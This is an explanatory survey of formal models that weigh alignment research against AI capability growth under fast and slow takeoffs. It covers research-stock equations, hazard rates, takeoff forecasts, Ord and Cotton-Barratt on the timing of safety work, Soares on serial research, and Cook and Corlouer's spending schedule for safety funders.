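# Formal models of alignment research racing capability growth at different takeoff speeds

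## The two growth processes and what takeoff speed changes

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Capability research lets those systems do more, through better training methods, better data and bigger training runs. The two happen at the same time, often in the same company. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built formal models that treat them as two growing quantities, to work out which is ahead when AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe.

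The outcome of the race depends in good part on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. "Fast" and "slow" refer only to calendar time, with a fast takeoff lasting months and a slow one lasting years. A hundred human safety researchers put in 50 researcher-years during a six-month takeoff and 500 during a five-year one. Some of their work also takes serial time that hiring can't shorten, because one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. But AI systems late in takeoff can do research themselves, perhaps in enormous quantity, so a short takeoff doesn't necessarily mean little research gets done.

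### Stocks of knowledge

Capability (A) is an index of what the most advanced AI system can do. Safety knowledge (S) is the accumulated body of methods that lower the danger of AI systems at a given capability. Models treat both as stocks because research results last. For example, a test for deceptive behaviour devised this year will still be there next year. Researchers' hours and the compute (processor time) for their experiments are the flow that adds to each stock, and this flow can rise or fall quickly. A company can double its safety team in a quarter, but it cannot double the team's knowledge that fast.

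The economist Charles Jones gave the relation between flow and stock its standard form in 1995, in a model of economic growth, and the recent literature on AI takes it over nearly unchanged. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the stock grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here R is research input and δ only sets the units. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 0.5, four times the staff makes progress twice as fast. The exponent β is positive and accounts for ideas becoming harder to find once the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data, have been discovered.

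Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). As A rises, this rate falls unless R rises too. It holds steady when λ · g_R = β · g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research input. The ratio λ/β then equals g_A/g_R, and one can try to observe both of those rates. This ratio is called the returns to research, r, and it is the number of times the stock doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put both rates for AI at roughly a tripling each year, which makes r = 1. They had no data on how laboratories divide their spending between staff and compute, so they treat this value as rough.

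Safety knowledge gets the same equation with its own δ, λ and β, for which far less evidence exists.

### When AI does the research

While humans supply the research input, R grows through hiring, which has limits. Once AI systems do the work, R grows with A. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, or equivalently r is above 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and if r is exactly 1, growth is a steady exponential.

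Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a toy example of this in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI worker takes three months to write three research papers, which double the efficiency of its software, so that two copies can run on the same chips. The next doubling is harder. If it takes four papers, the two workers finish in two months and progress has sped up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress has slowed down. The table extends both cases by two more doublings at the same ratio.

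| Doubling | AI workers | Papers, r ≈ 2.4 | Months, r ≈ 2.4 | Papers, r ≈ 0.7 | Months, r ≈ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 21.3 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 8 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 56.9 | 7.1 |
| Total | | | 7.2 | | 19.4 |

The values of r assume λ = 1, meaning no duplicated work. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns alone don't determine which one occurs. That depends on whether each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the last. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues rightly object that he left out this condition.

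The months in the faster case (3, 2, 1.3, 0.9 and so on) never total more than nine, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings within nine months, which no physical process can achieve. Presumably something outside the equation limits growth first, and the literature suggests several candidates. Experiments need compute, which does not multiply when the number of AI researchers does. High-quality data may run short. Some components of an AI system have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. Or AI may speed up only part of the work. If the cost of training has two equal parts that add together, and AI drives one of them to zero, total efficiency doubles and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they think this kind of uneven progress is very likely.

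The equation also does not imply that any of the extra labour goes to safety. Suppose λ = β = 1 for both stocks, AI workers do only capability research, and a human team of constant size does the safety research. Capability then doubles at a fixed interval, say every three months, while safety knowledge grows by a fixed amount over the same interval, say a tenth of its starting level. After two and a half years, capability has doubled ten times, a factor of about a thousand, and safety knowledge has doubled once. The two indices have no common unit, so this calculation cannot show whether safety research is adequate. It does explain why several models solve for the safety share, the fraction of a developer's compute or research labour that goes to safety.

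### Hazard

A model also needs to convert the two stocks into a probability of catastrophe. Hazard is the chance per month (or per year) that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Summing it over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if catastrophe has not already happened. This gap grows with H, and at H = 1 the probability is 63 percent. Modellers like hazards because they can be added across periods, unlike probabilities. A second year at 0.02 a month brings H to 0.36 and the probability over both years to about 30 percent.

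A state hazard accumulates for each month that a system of a given capability exists or is in use. For example, thieves have a new chance every month to steal a dangerous model. A step hazard accumulates for each unit of capability gained. For example, a training run might produce a system with aims that nobody intended. If the danger comes from the run itself, it doesn't depend on how soon the next run follows. At a step hazard of 0.02 per unit, a climb of six units gives H = 0.12, the same total as the year in the first example. A shorter takeoff reduces the total state hazard because there are fewer months, but it leaves the total step hazard unchanged because the capability gain is the same.

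Safety knowledge can lower either kind of hazard. Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers later hazard, and the models represent it in very different ways.

### How long takeoff might last

The most detailed forecast of takeoff length comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates an AI company passing a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder, able to replace the company's whole coding staff. The last is superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by about twice the margin between the best humans and the median professional. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, getting from the first to the last takes less than a year in 26 percent of simulations and less than three years in 43 percent. Lifland raises these figures to 30 and 60 percent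 to account for what the model leaves out, chiefly the automation of chip design and manufacture. His adjusted estimate leaves a 40 percent chance that takeoff lasts longer than three years or never finishes.

Research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them, drives the fast cases. Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding matter less and less, because the company is short of compute for experiments and can only get more out of each one. In 38 percent of the model's simulations, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer. An earlier model by the same group, AI Futures Project, was behind its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and had every doubling take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Doublings take longer in the newer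 model mainly because the group re-estimated how quickly AI systems improve at taste, using the speed at which they had moved through the human range on other measures.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), start from a different measurement, how quickly software has come to need less compute for the same performance. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, according to Tadepalli's collection of published estimates. AI Futures Project objects that they express every improvement as a gain in the number of parallel workers, an awkward unit for better judgement, and that their calculation leaves out growth in the company's compute. This omission matters most in the slow cases, where new chips can carry a company to superintelligence after software progress has faded.

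The published range for r covers everything from an abrupt takeoff to none at all without more chips. If AI does all the research and λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that takeoff needs ten doublings and the first takes three months. Takeoff then lasts under eight months at r = 3.6, about nineteen months at r = 1.2, and thousands of years at r = 0.4. If each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, as in the median taste-only case of AI Futures, takeoff lasts six and a half years. The comparison between the two models is only qualitative, because one measures software efficiency and the other measures research speed.

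In a paper dated 27 October 2026, Tadepalli thinks that a single r does not capture the real condition for accelerating progress. The standard equation lets quantity substitute for quality without limit, so it implausibly implies that enough first-year computing students would outdo one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two margins: the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Neither can make up for the other, because greater efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that only humans can do, while a larger share alone means that a fixed amount of compute must cover more tasks. Progress accelerates only if both margins have returns above 1.

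The estimated returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the share of tasks. The second estimate relies on the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. On Tadepalli's estimate of how research work divides between long and short tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Both returns are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22 respectively. Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws of the inputs. Tadepalli rightly warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Estimates of efficiency growth alone run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year (in logarithmic units), and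 settling that one number would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The paper gives no length for takeoff, which depends not only on the threshold for accelerating progress but also on how quickly one round of improvement feeds the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between a gain in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. Retraining is an obvious source of delay. Davidson argued that a company could shorten it: when software is improving ten-thousandfold, training for one month instead of three gives up a factor of three but gets the new system running two months earlier.

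The modellers also claim little for their own numbers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and its author complains that one of the 33, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures forecasters, trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about any parameter. He seems right. Lifland's percentages are a considered judgement supported by a simulation, so anyone using them in a model of safety research should test it with both a one-year and a ten-year takeoff.

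### Research automation in late 2026

AI systems already do a substantial part of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own measure of this in September 2026, in Favaro and Wright's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright sorted the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude still works under human supervision on the tasks it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

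Tadepalli does not use the 26 percent figure, because Anthropic has not published the list of tasks, but the model gives a rough idea of what it would mean for the pace of research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and the company has unlimited compute to run it, research capacity is at most (1 − α)^(−2.56) times what the human staff could manage alone, under the baseline assumption about how well one task substitutes for another. This ceiling is about 2.2 for α = 0.26, about 6 for α = 0.5, and over 350 for α = 0.9. The true gain should be well under the ceiling, because compute is limited and the calculation generously treats work that Claude leads as work that needs no humans. Most of the possible speedup from automation comes when few human tasks are left, so a company could report a rapidly rising share for some time and see only a modest change in the pace of progress.

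Cunningham and colleagues test the feedback loop more directly. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. Progress accelerates without more people or chips only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the returns to research, which they set at 1. The second is how much the index rises with better algorithms, about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third is how much each additional point raises research productivity. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each point has to raise productivity by at least about 15 percent.

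They estimate what a point adds at present by comparing two moments. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside Anthropic's coding agent, no study had convincingly shown that AI sped engineers up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed for the April 2026 system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. The product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

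The 9 percent figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported speed-ups of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold speed-up would lower the figure to about 4 percent per point. Research also speeds up less than engineering, since much of it is waiting for experiments. However, the figure could be too low because it is an average over sixteen points, while the condition concerns the latest one. If the early points added almost nothing, the recent ones added more than 9 percent each, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company would not shift its compute that much for a tool that adds nothing, though OpenAI did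 not report the size of the share or what it gained from the shift.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that acceleration, if it comes, may be narrow. AI systems improve fastest at work that a computer can check easily, such as making a training run more efficient, and the feedback loop needs only those skills to continue. Skills that are harder to check could lag well behind. A single index A cannot show this difference, nor can a single figure for research productivity applied to both stocks. An AI system that triples the pace of capability research may speed up alignment research much less, because wrong answers there can be hard to recognise.

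## Ord: which safety work is worth more early and which late

The equation for safety knowledge counts a researcher-year the same whether it falls ten years before takeoff or in the middle of it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the date can plausibly change the value of the work tenfold in either direction. Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord gives five considerations and a few rough numbers, but no formula. Of the five, nearsightedness favours late work, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour early work.

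### The five considerations

Nearsightedness means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that AI wasn't the main danger, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. The same work might also have been easier later, with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

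Course setting is work on whether a field is heading in the right direction. It is more valuable early, because mistakes grow with time. If a movement trains specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, each year of delay adds more people with the wrong training. Ord counted his own paper as course setting.

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean a lasting gain in ability that takes little to maintain, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. People who train at the start of a career have longer to use what they learn. For organisations, Ord puts particular weight on reducing the risk of collapse.

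Growth is work that increases the labour available later. Money invested at a real return of a few percent buys about twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can do much better because recruits recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting early could very well yield a hundred hours of work later. Recruiting yields less once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or break it.

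Work has serial depth when its steps must be done one after another, as when the builder of a skyscraper has to finish one storey before beginning the next. This favours starting early. Ord was least sure of this consideration, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that people should put more of their effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks after that. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years before it arrived. He allowed for some early research on specific risks to learn whether they were real, to give the subject academic standing, or to keep a movement from relying on abstractions alone. The decade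 ended in 2024, so by his timetable research on specific risks should now get a larger share of the effort.

### A person-year of recruiting

If a field grows by a fraction g each year because its members recruit, a person-year of recruiting now becomes (1 + g)^T person-years of labour after T years. Much of AI safety's staff and money has come from the effective altruism community, which has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year according to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

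| Years of growth | Person-years gained at 10% a year | Person-years gained at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 9.3 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 265 |

Ord's hundredfold return on recruiting requires growth of about 20 percent a year for 25 years, or 14 percent for 35. If a person-year of research at the end of that period counts as 1, a person-year of research now counts as 0.1, provided Ord's discount for nearsightedness is right. Recruiting now would then be worth about a thousand times as much as research now, which is hard to believe. The formula attributes all later growth to the recruiter, although some people would have joined anyway, and it assumes that nothing interrupts the growth. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), which computes a spending schedule for safety funders, estimates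 that effective altruist funding grew by 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. But the FTX Foundation, one of the two big funders it names, collapsed in November 2022.

### Weighting scenarios in which AI comes soon

Ord treated the arrival of AI as a date some decades off. His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt asked what changes when nobody knows the date. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) assumes that we don't know how hard the problem is. For example, solving it might take anything from 100 to 100,000 person-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Increasing the total work from 100 to 1,000 person-years then raises the chance of success from zero to one third, and reaching two thirds takes another 9,000. The chance rises with the logarithm of total work, so the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total. If AI comes soon, the total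 will be small and each person-year will count for more.

Cotton-Barratt compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S) with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years out (L):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of an extra unit of work, p is the probability of the scenario, n (for what Ord calls nearsightedness) is how relevant present work will turn out to be, and r is all the work the problem will have received by the time AI arrives. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed at the ratios between the early and late scenarios for p, n and r, and their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI by these estimates, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely.

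That model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. A second model assumes the opposite, that all growth in a field comes from the work already done. Someone who raises the field's total by 1 percent today therefore also raises it by 1 percent at every later date, and with logarithmic returns this is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Recruiting early still has a large advantage over doing a person-year of work at the end, but only because the late person-year is such a small part of the total by then. The ratio becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), where h is the total work done by a given date. The median guesses give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at later AI about 1.5 times as valuable.

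Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs are too uncertain to narrow the range much, since the first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest guesses and 153 with their highest. He also warned that the results depended a good deal on the logarithm.

The first formula also applies to takeoff speed. Suppose the field does 500 researcher-years of work before takeoff and 100 people keep working during it. The total is 550 researcher-years if takeoff lasts six months and 1,000 if it lasts five years. If the two cases are equally likely and the work is equally relevant to both, a researcher-year aimed at the fast case is worth 1.8 times as much as one aimed at the slow case. AI systems would probably contribute more research over five years than over six months, which would widen the gap.

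### Serial and parallel research

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute based his argument on serial depth, the consideration Ord trusted least. His post *A note about differential technological development* (2022) addresses researchers who admit that their work speeds up capability but defend it because it advances alignment more, for example by two units for every unit of capability.

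In Soares's toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 are split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 are split into four serial pieces of 25 years each, which extra staff cannot shorten. The four can run at the same time, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away and a project brings it two years closer, the serial work finishes a year too late, even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

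The result depends on which kind of work limits progress. Suppose instead that the longest serial piece takes ten years, and that 30 people work on the parallel part. In 26 years they complete only 780 of the 900 person-years needed. A project that shortens the time available by two years reduces their total to 720, but if it also contributes 200 person-years of alignment research, they finish in time. So the two-for-one defence can succeed when parallel labour is short, but it fails when a serial chain is the limit, because a ratio of units implies that all alignment research is interchangeable.

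Soares thinks progress is limited by the work that has to be done in sequence. Watching how AI systems behave is parallel work, since a thousand people can do it at once. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is serial, and he thinks a field may need a new generation of researchers, trained on half-right ideas, before anyone gets beyond them. He offers no measurement of how long this takes. Under the standard research equation with λ = 0.5, a field could make 25 years of progress in one year by employing 625 times as many people, whereas in Soares's model no number of people would be enough. Even a field that fits λ = 0.5 on average could contain one problem that takes 25 years however many people work on it.

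One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that building AGI may have a serial chain of its own, so a project that contributes only to the parallel part of capability research barely moves the date. That is a good objection, because all the harm in the toy model comes from the two lost years. Another reader noted that some serial steps in alignment have to wait for better AI systems to study. In image recognition, for example, people can make little sense of the features that small networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can understand most of the features that larger networks learn from photographs.

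A third reader objected that Soares's examples come from theory and mathematics, and that engineering goes much faster when a country puts enough people on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. A fourth reader thought that in a slow takeoff, aligned AI of about human level could help to align its successors. Soares expected a handful of years at most between early AGI and the end of the race. His argument holds if alignment requires a long series of steps that must be done in order, but neither he nor his critics showed whether it does.

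### When takeoff is short

Ord had a timescale of decades in mind, and a takeoff of a few months changes all five considerations. Nearsightedness is normally a reason to wait, because people see a dangerous system best when it is close. Researchers can do much of their work with that clear view in a five-year takeoff, but in a six-month one they have to do more of it beforehand, on systems that may differ from the ones that matter. Course setting also has to come earlier, because researchers who discover two months in that they chose the wrong method have only four months left to change. Training a new researcher takes longer than the six-month takeoff, and recruiting enlarges the field by only 5 to 12 percent in that time at the growth rates in the table.

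AI labour could make saving money and securing compute more important as early preparation than recruiting. As Forethought points out, a funder can employ as many copies of a capable AI worker as it can pay for, all equally skilled, without searching for candidates. *Which questions can't we punt* (2026), an essay on research into AI strategy, argues that if AI systems will later supply far more research than people can, a person's work today may be worth orders of magnitude less unless it is useful before that help arrives, improves the help, or brings it sooner. The same probably applies to much technical safety research, but researchers cannot rely on an AI system to determine whether that system can be trusted with alignment research.

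Serial depth becomes the hardest constraint, because a chain of human steps that takes years can't be completed in six months. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, therefore puts great weight on automated researchers that match the best human experts. They could work at least as well as people and much faster, and might fit several serial years of thinking into one calendar year. They would still have to wait for training runs and long experiments.

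### Broad timelines

Ord returned to timing in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), which gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. He argues that because experts disagree so much, anyone's forecast should be about this wide, and people should plan for the whole range instead of picking a year.

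Ord's example is a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. With recruiting, one person-year becomes 3.1 after five years of 25 percent annual growth, or 2.4 after the same discount. At 10 percent growth, the discounted figure is 1.3. Both beat a person-year of direct work now, ignoring nearsightedness. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* puts the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at a half. That lowers the two results to 1.5 and 0.8, so recruiting at the slower growth rate is worth less than direct work now. Ord adds that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it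 remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

The commenter still thinks most people should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives early, because those scenarios are riskier, they are easier to plan for since the world in them is closer to the present one, and work aimed at them carries over to later scenarios better than the reverse. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord agreed that such work has special advantages but rejected advising everyone to do only that. He thinks governments hedge too little against early AI, while people already working on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. Of the commenter's three reasons, the one about work carrying over seems to matter most, and it is weakest for the kind of research Soares describes, because a field that only takes on projects of two or three years will never start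 a theoretical programme that needs 25.

Ord's 80 percent figure also doesn't account for a link between when AI arrives and how fast takeoff is. Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AI arrives later, partly because the same difficulties that delay AI would also slow progress afterward. A ten-year project would then help mainly in worlds with a slow takeoff. People and AI systems would have time to do a great deal of safety research in those worlds anyway, so by Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, each extra unit of work is worth less there.

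## Cook and Corlouer: a spending schedule for safety funders

A safety funder has to decide how much to spend each year and how much to keep invested. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer worked out a spending schedule in their 2022 paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk. They imagine a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money set aside for AI risk, at least $4 billion by their estimate, and who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. They tentatively conclude that this funder should spend at least 5 percent of its capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. Actual spending was at most 3 percent a year.

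### Money, research and influence

The funder holds three stocks: money (M), research (S) and influence (I). Research means safety knowledge together with trained researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's say in how developers build AGI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. With the paper's own guesses filled in, and money counted in millions of dollars, the stocks change at these rates:

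dM/dt = r · M − x_S − x_I

dS/dt = x_S^0.3 − 0.03 · S

dI/dt = x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 · c − 0.25 · I

The funder chooses x_S and x_I, the yearly spending on research and on influence. Unspent money earns a return r, which starts at 20 percent because effective altruist capital had grown about that fast since 2015. The return falls over roughly ten years towards 8.5 percent, the historical return on American shares.

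The second equation is the standard research equation with λ = 0.3 and β = 1, plus a term for depreciation. Doubling a year's spending adds only 23 percent to the research it produces, so $100 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as $1 billion in a single year. This is a strong reason to start early. The depreciation term reduces the value of past research by 3 percent a year as it goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer guessed that 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. That is a loss of about 4 to 15 percent a year, so 3 percent is reasonable only if other safety research keeps its value longer.

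Influence fades much faster, with half of it gone in 2.8 years, because the developers who listen to the funder may fall behind others who don't. The factor I^0.3 represents reputation, which makes further influence easier to win, and c represents competition from other groups that want to sway developers. By the paper's estimate, a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and will eventually buy 2 percent as much.

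Past spending determines how much research and influence the funder starts with. Open Philanthropy had given $243.5 million to work on AI risk since August 2015. Cook and Corlouer assumed that this was two thirds of the total, which would make the total about $365 million, less than a tenth of the money not yet spent.

### From the stocks to a probability of success

Preparedness, P, combines research and influence:

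P = (0.6 · S^0.3 + 0.4 · I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

If the exponent were 1 instead of 0.3, enough research could make up for having no influence. The lower the exponent, the more the scarcer stock limits the total. The paper treats AGI safety as mainly a technical problem, but one that nobody can solve in practice without influencing the developers.

If AGI arrives at time t, the probability of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l · (P − P₀)))

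This curve is S-shaped. Extra preparedness raises P most when the odds are about even, and only slightly when P is very low or close to 1. The user sets the curve by choosing its steepness, l, and the probability of success if AGI arrived immediately. In the medium case, that probability is 10 percent and l is 0.1, so reaching even odds takes 22 more units of preparedness. The easy case starts at 25 percent and takes 5.5 more units, while the hard case starts at 4 percent and takes 64.

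Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the model weights Q by a log-normal distribution p(t), which has a long tail of late dates. The funder maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt

This is the overall probability of success, discounted by 2 percent a year in case another catastrophe or someone else's solution makes the funder's work irrelevant.

At the optimum, the last dollar is worth the same whether it is spent on research, spent on influence or saved. If there is no warning before AGI, research spending should therefore grow at the rate (r − k)/0.7, where k is the rate at which an extra unit of research loses value by being finished later, mainly because AGI may come first. If r is 8.5 percent and k is 3 percent, spending should grow by about 8 percent a year. If AGI is likely soon and k is 15 percent, spending should start high and shrink by about 9 percent a year.

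### The recommended rates

Cook and Corlouer solved the equations numerically for three levels of difficulty and three median arrival dates. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the relative gain in U over spending 4 percent a year forever.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
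| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

Even 4 percent was more than funders were spending. By the paper's count, Open Philanthropy spent at most 2.6 percent of its AI risk money in 2021, and the FTX Future Fund had spent at most 1.9 percent since it started.

The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the faster the funder should spend. If the median arrival date is 2030, the funder should also spend faster when the problem is harder. With a median of 2040 or 2050, a harder problem means it should spend more slowly, because spending achieves little on the flat lower part of the S-curve and the funder has time to save until it has enough to reach the steep part.

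Raising annual spending from 3 to 12 percent of $4 billion, or from $120 million to $480 million, buys only about 50 percent more research. The optimal schedule is just 5 to 15 percent better than spending exactly the interest and keeping the capital constant. Spending the interest is already aggressive here, though, because returns start at 20 percent and it means paying out roughly 14 percent a year up to 2030.

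Each cell of the table depends on a single set of guesses by Cook, who says he thought about each guess for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he drew nearly all of the inputs at random from ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. He ran few samples, but these lower rates are a better guide than any cell in the table, because no funder knows which cell applies to it.

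Cook and Corlouer find that the funder should spend faster if research gets cheaper as it accumulates, which they call parallel, but also if it gets more expensive, which they call serial. This puzzled them, and they left the serial result for later work. That result has little to do with the serial research that worries Soares, because in their model a funder can always speed up progress by spending more, and no step has to wait for another.

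An earlier model by Michael Dickens gives much lower rates. His funder also faces a log-normal arrival date for AGI, doesn't know how much research safety requires, and sets its spending once a decade. Spending peaks at 3 percent a year if the median arrival is around 2050. If the median is ten years away, spending is 5 percent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 percent after that. The rates are probably lower partly because Dickens's funder also values money left over after AGI goes well, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder has no other use for it. In a draft that left this out, Dickens's funder spent a much larger share each decade. His model also assumes that money turns into research instantly at any scale, which removes the penalty for spending late and all at once. In both models, earlier AGI calls for faster spending.

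### The fire alarm

In the main results, the funder gets no warning. An optional part of the model adds a "fire alarm" that tells the funder exactly how long remains until AGI. The funder then spends a fixed fraction of its money at a constant rate until AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer guess 10 percent, since some assets may be hard to sell quickly and the funder may doubt the alarm. They guess that the warning would come six months before AGI, with a 90 percent interval from one month to two years. They base this on how far behind they think a less careful company would be if the leader had built AGI and was holding it back for safety.

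Takeoff speed enters the model as the length of the warning. Leaving aside any help from earlier work, a funder that spends a sum F over T years buys F^η · T^(1−η) units of research, where η is the exponent on yearly spending. The paper sets η at 0.05 for the warning period, because the most useful work might happen inside a few secure laboratories. Ten times the money would buy just 12 percent more research. The table shows how much research the same sum buys at each warning length, relative to a six-month warning.

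| Length of warning | Research bought, η = 0.05 | Research bought, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Six months | 1 | 1 |
| One year | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Two years | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The paper's numerical results imply that a shorter warning would call for slower spending. Compared with no warning, a six-month warning with 10 percent of the money available raises U by 36 percent, and a one-year warning with 20 percent available raises it by 56 percent. In both cases the funder should also spend faster *before* the alarm. Yet one would expect a shorter warning to favour earlier spending, because money held back for the end is nearly wasted in a fast takeoff with one month's warning. Cook likewise expects that removing the alarm from his random draws would call for faster spending.

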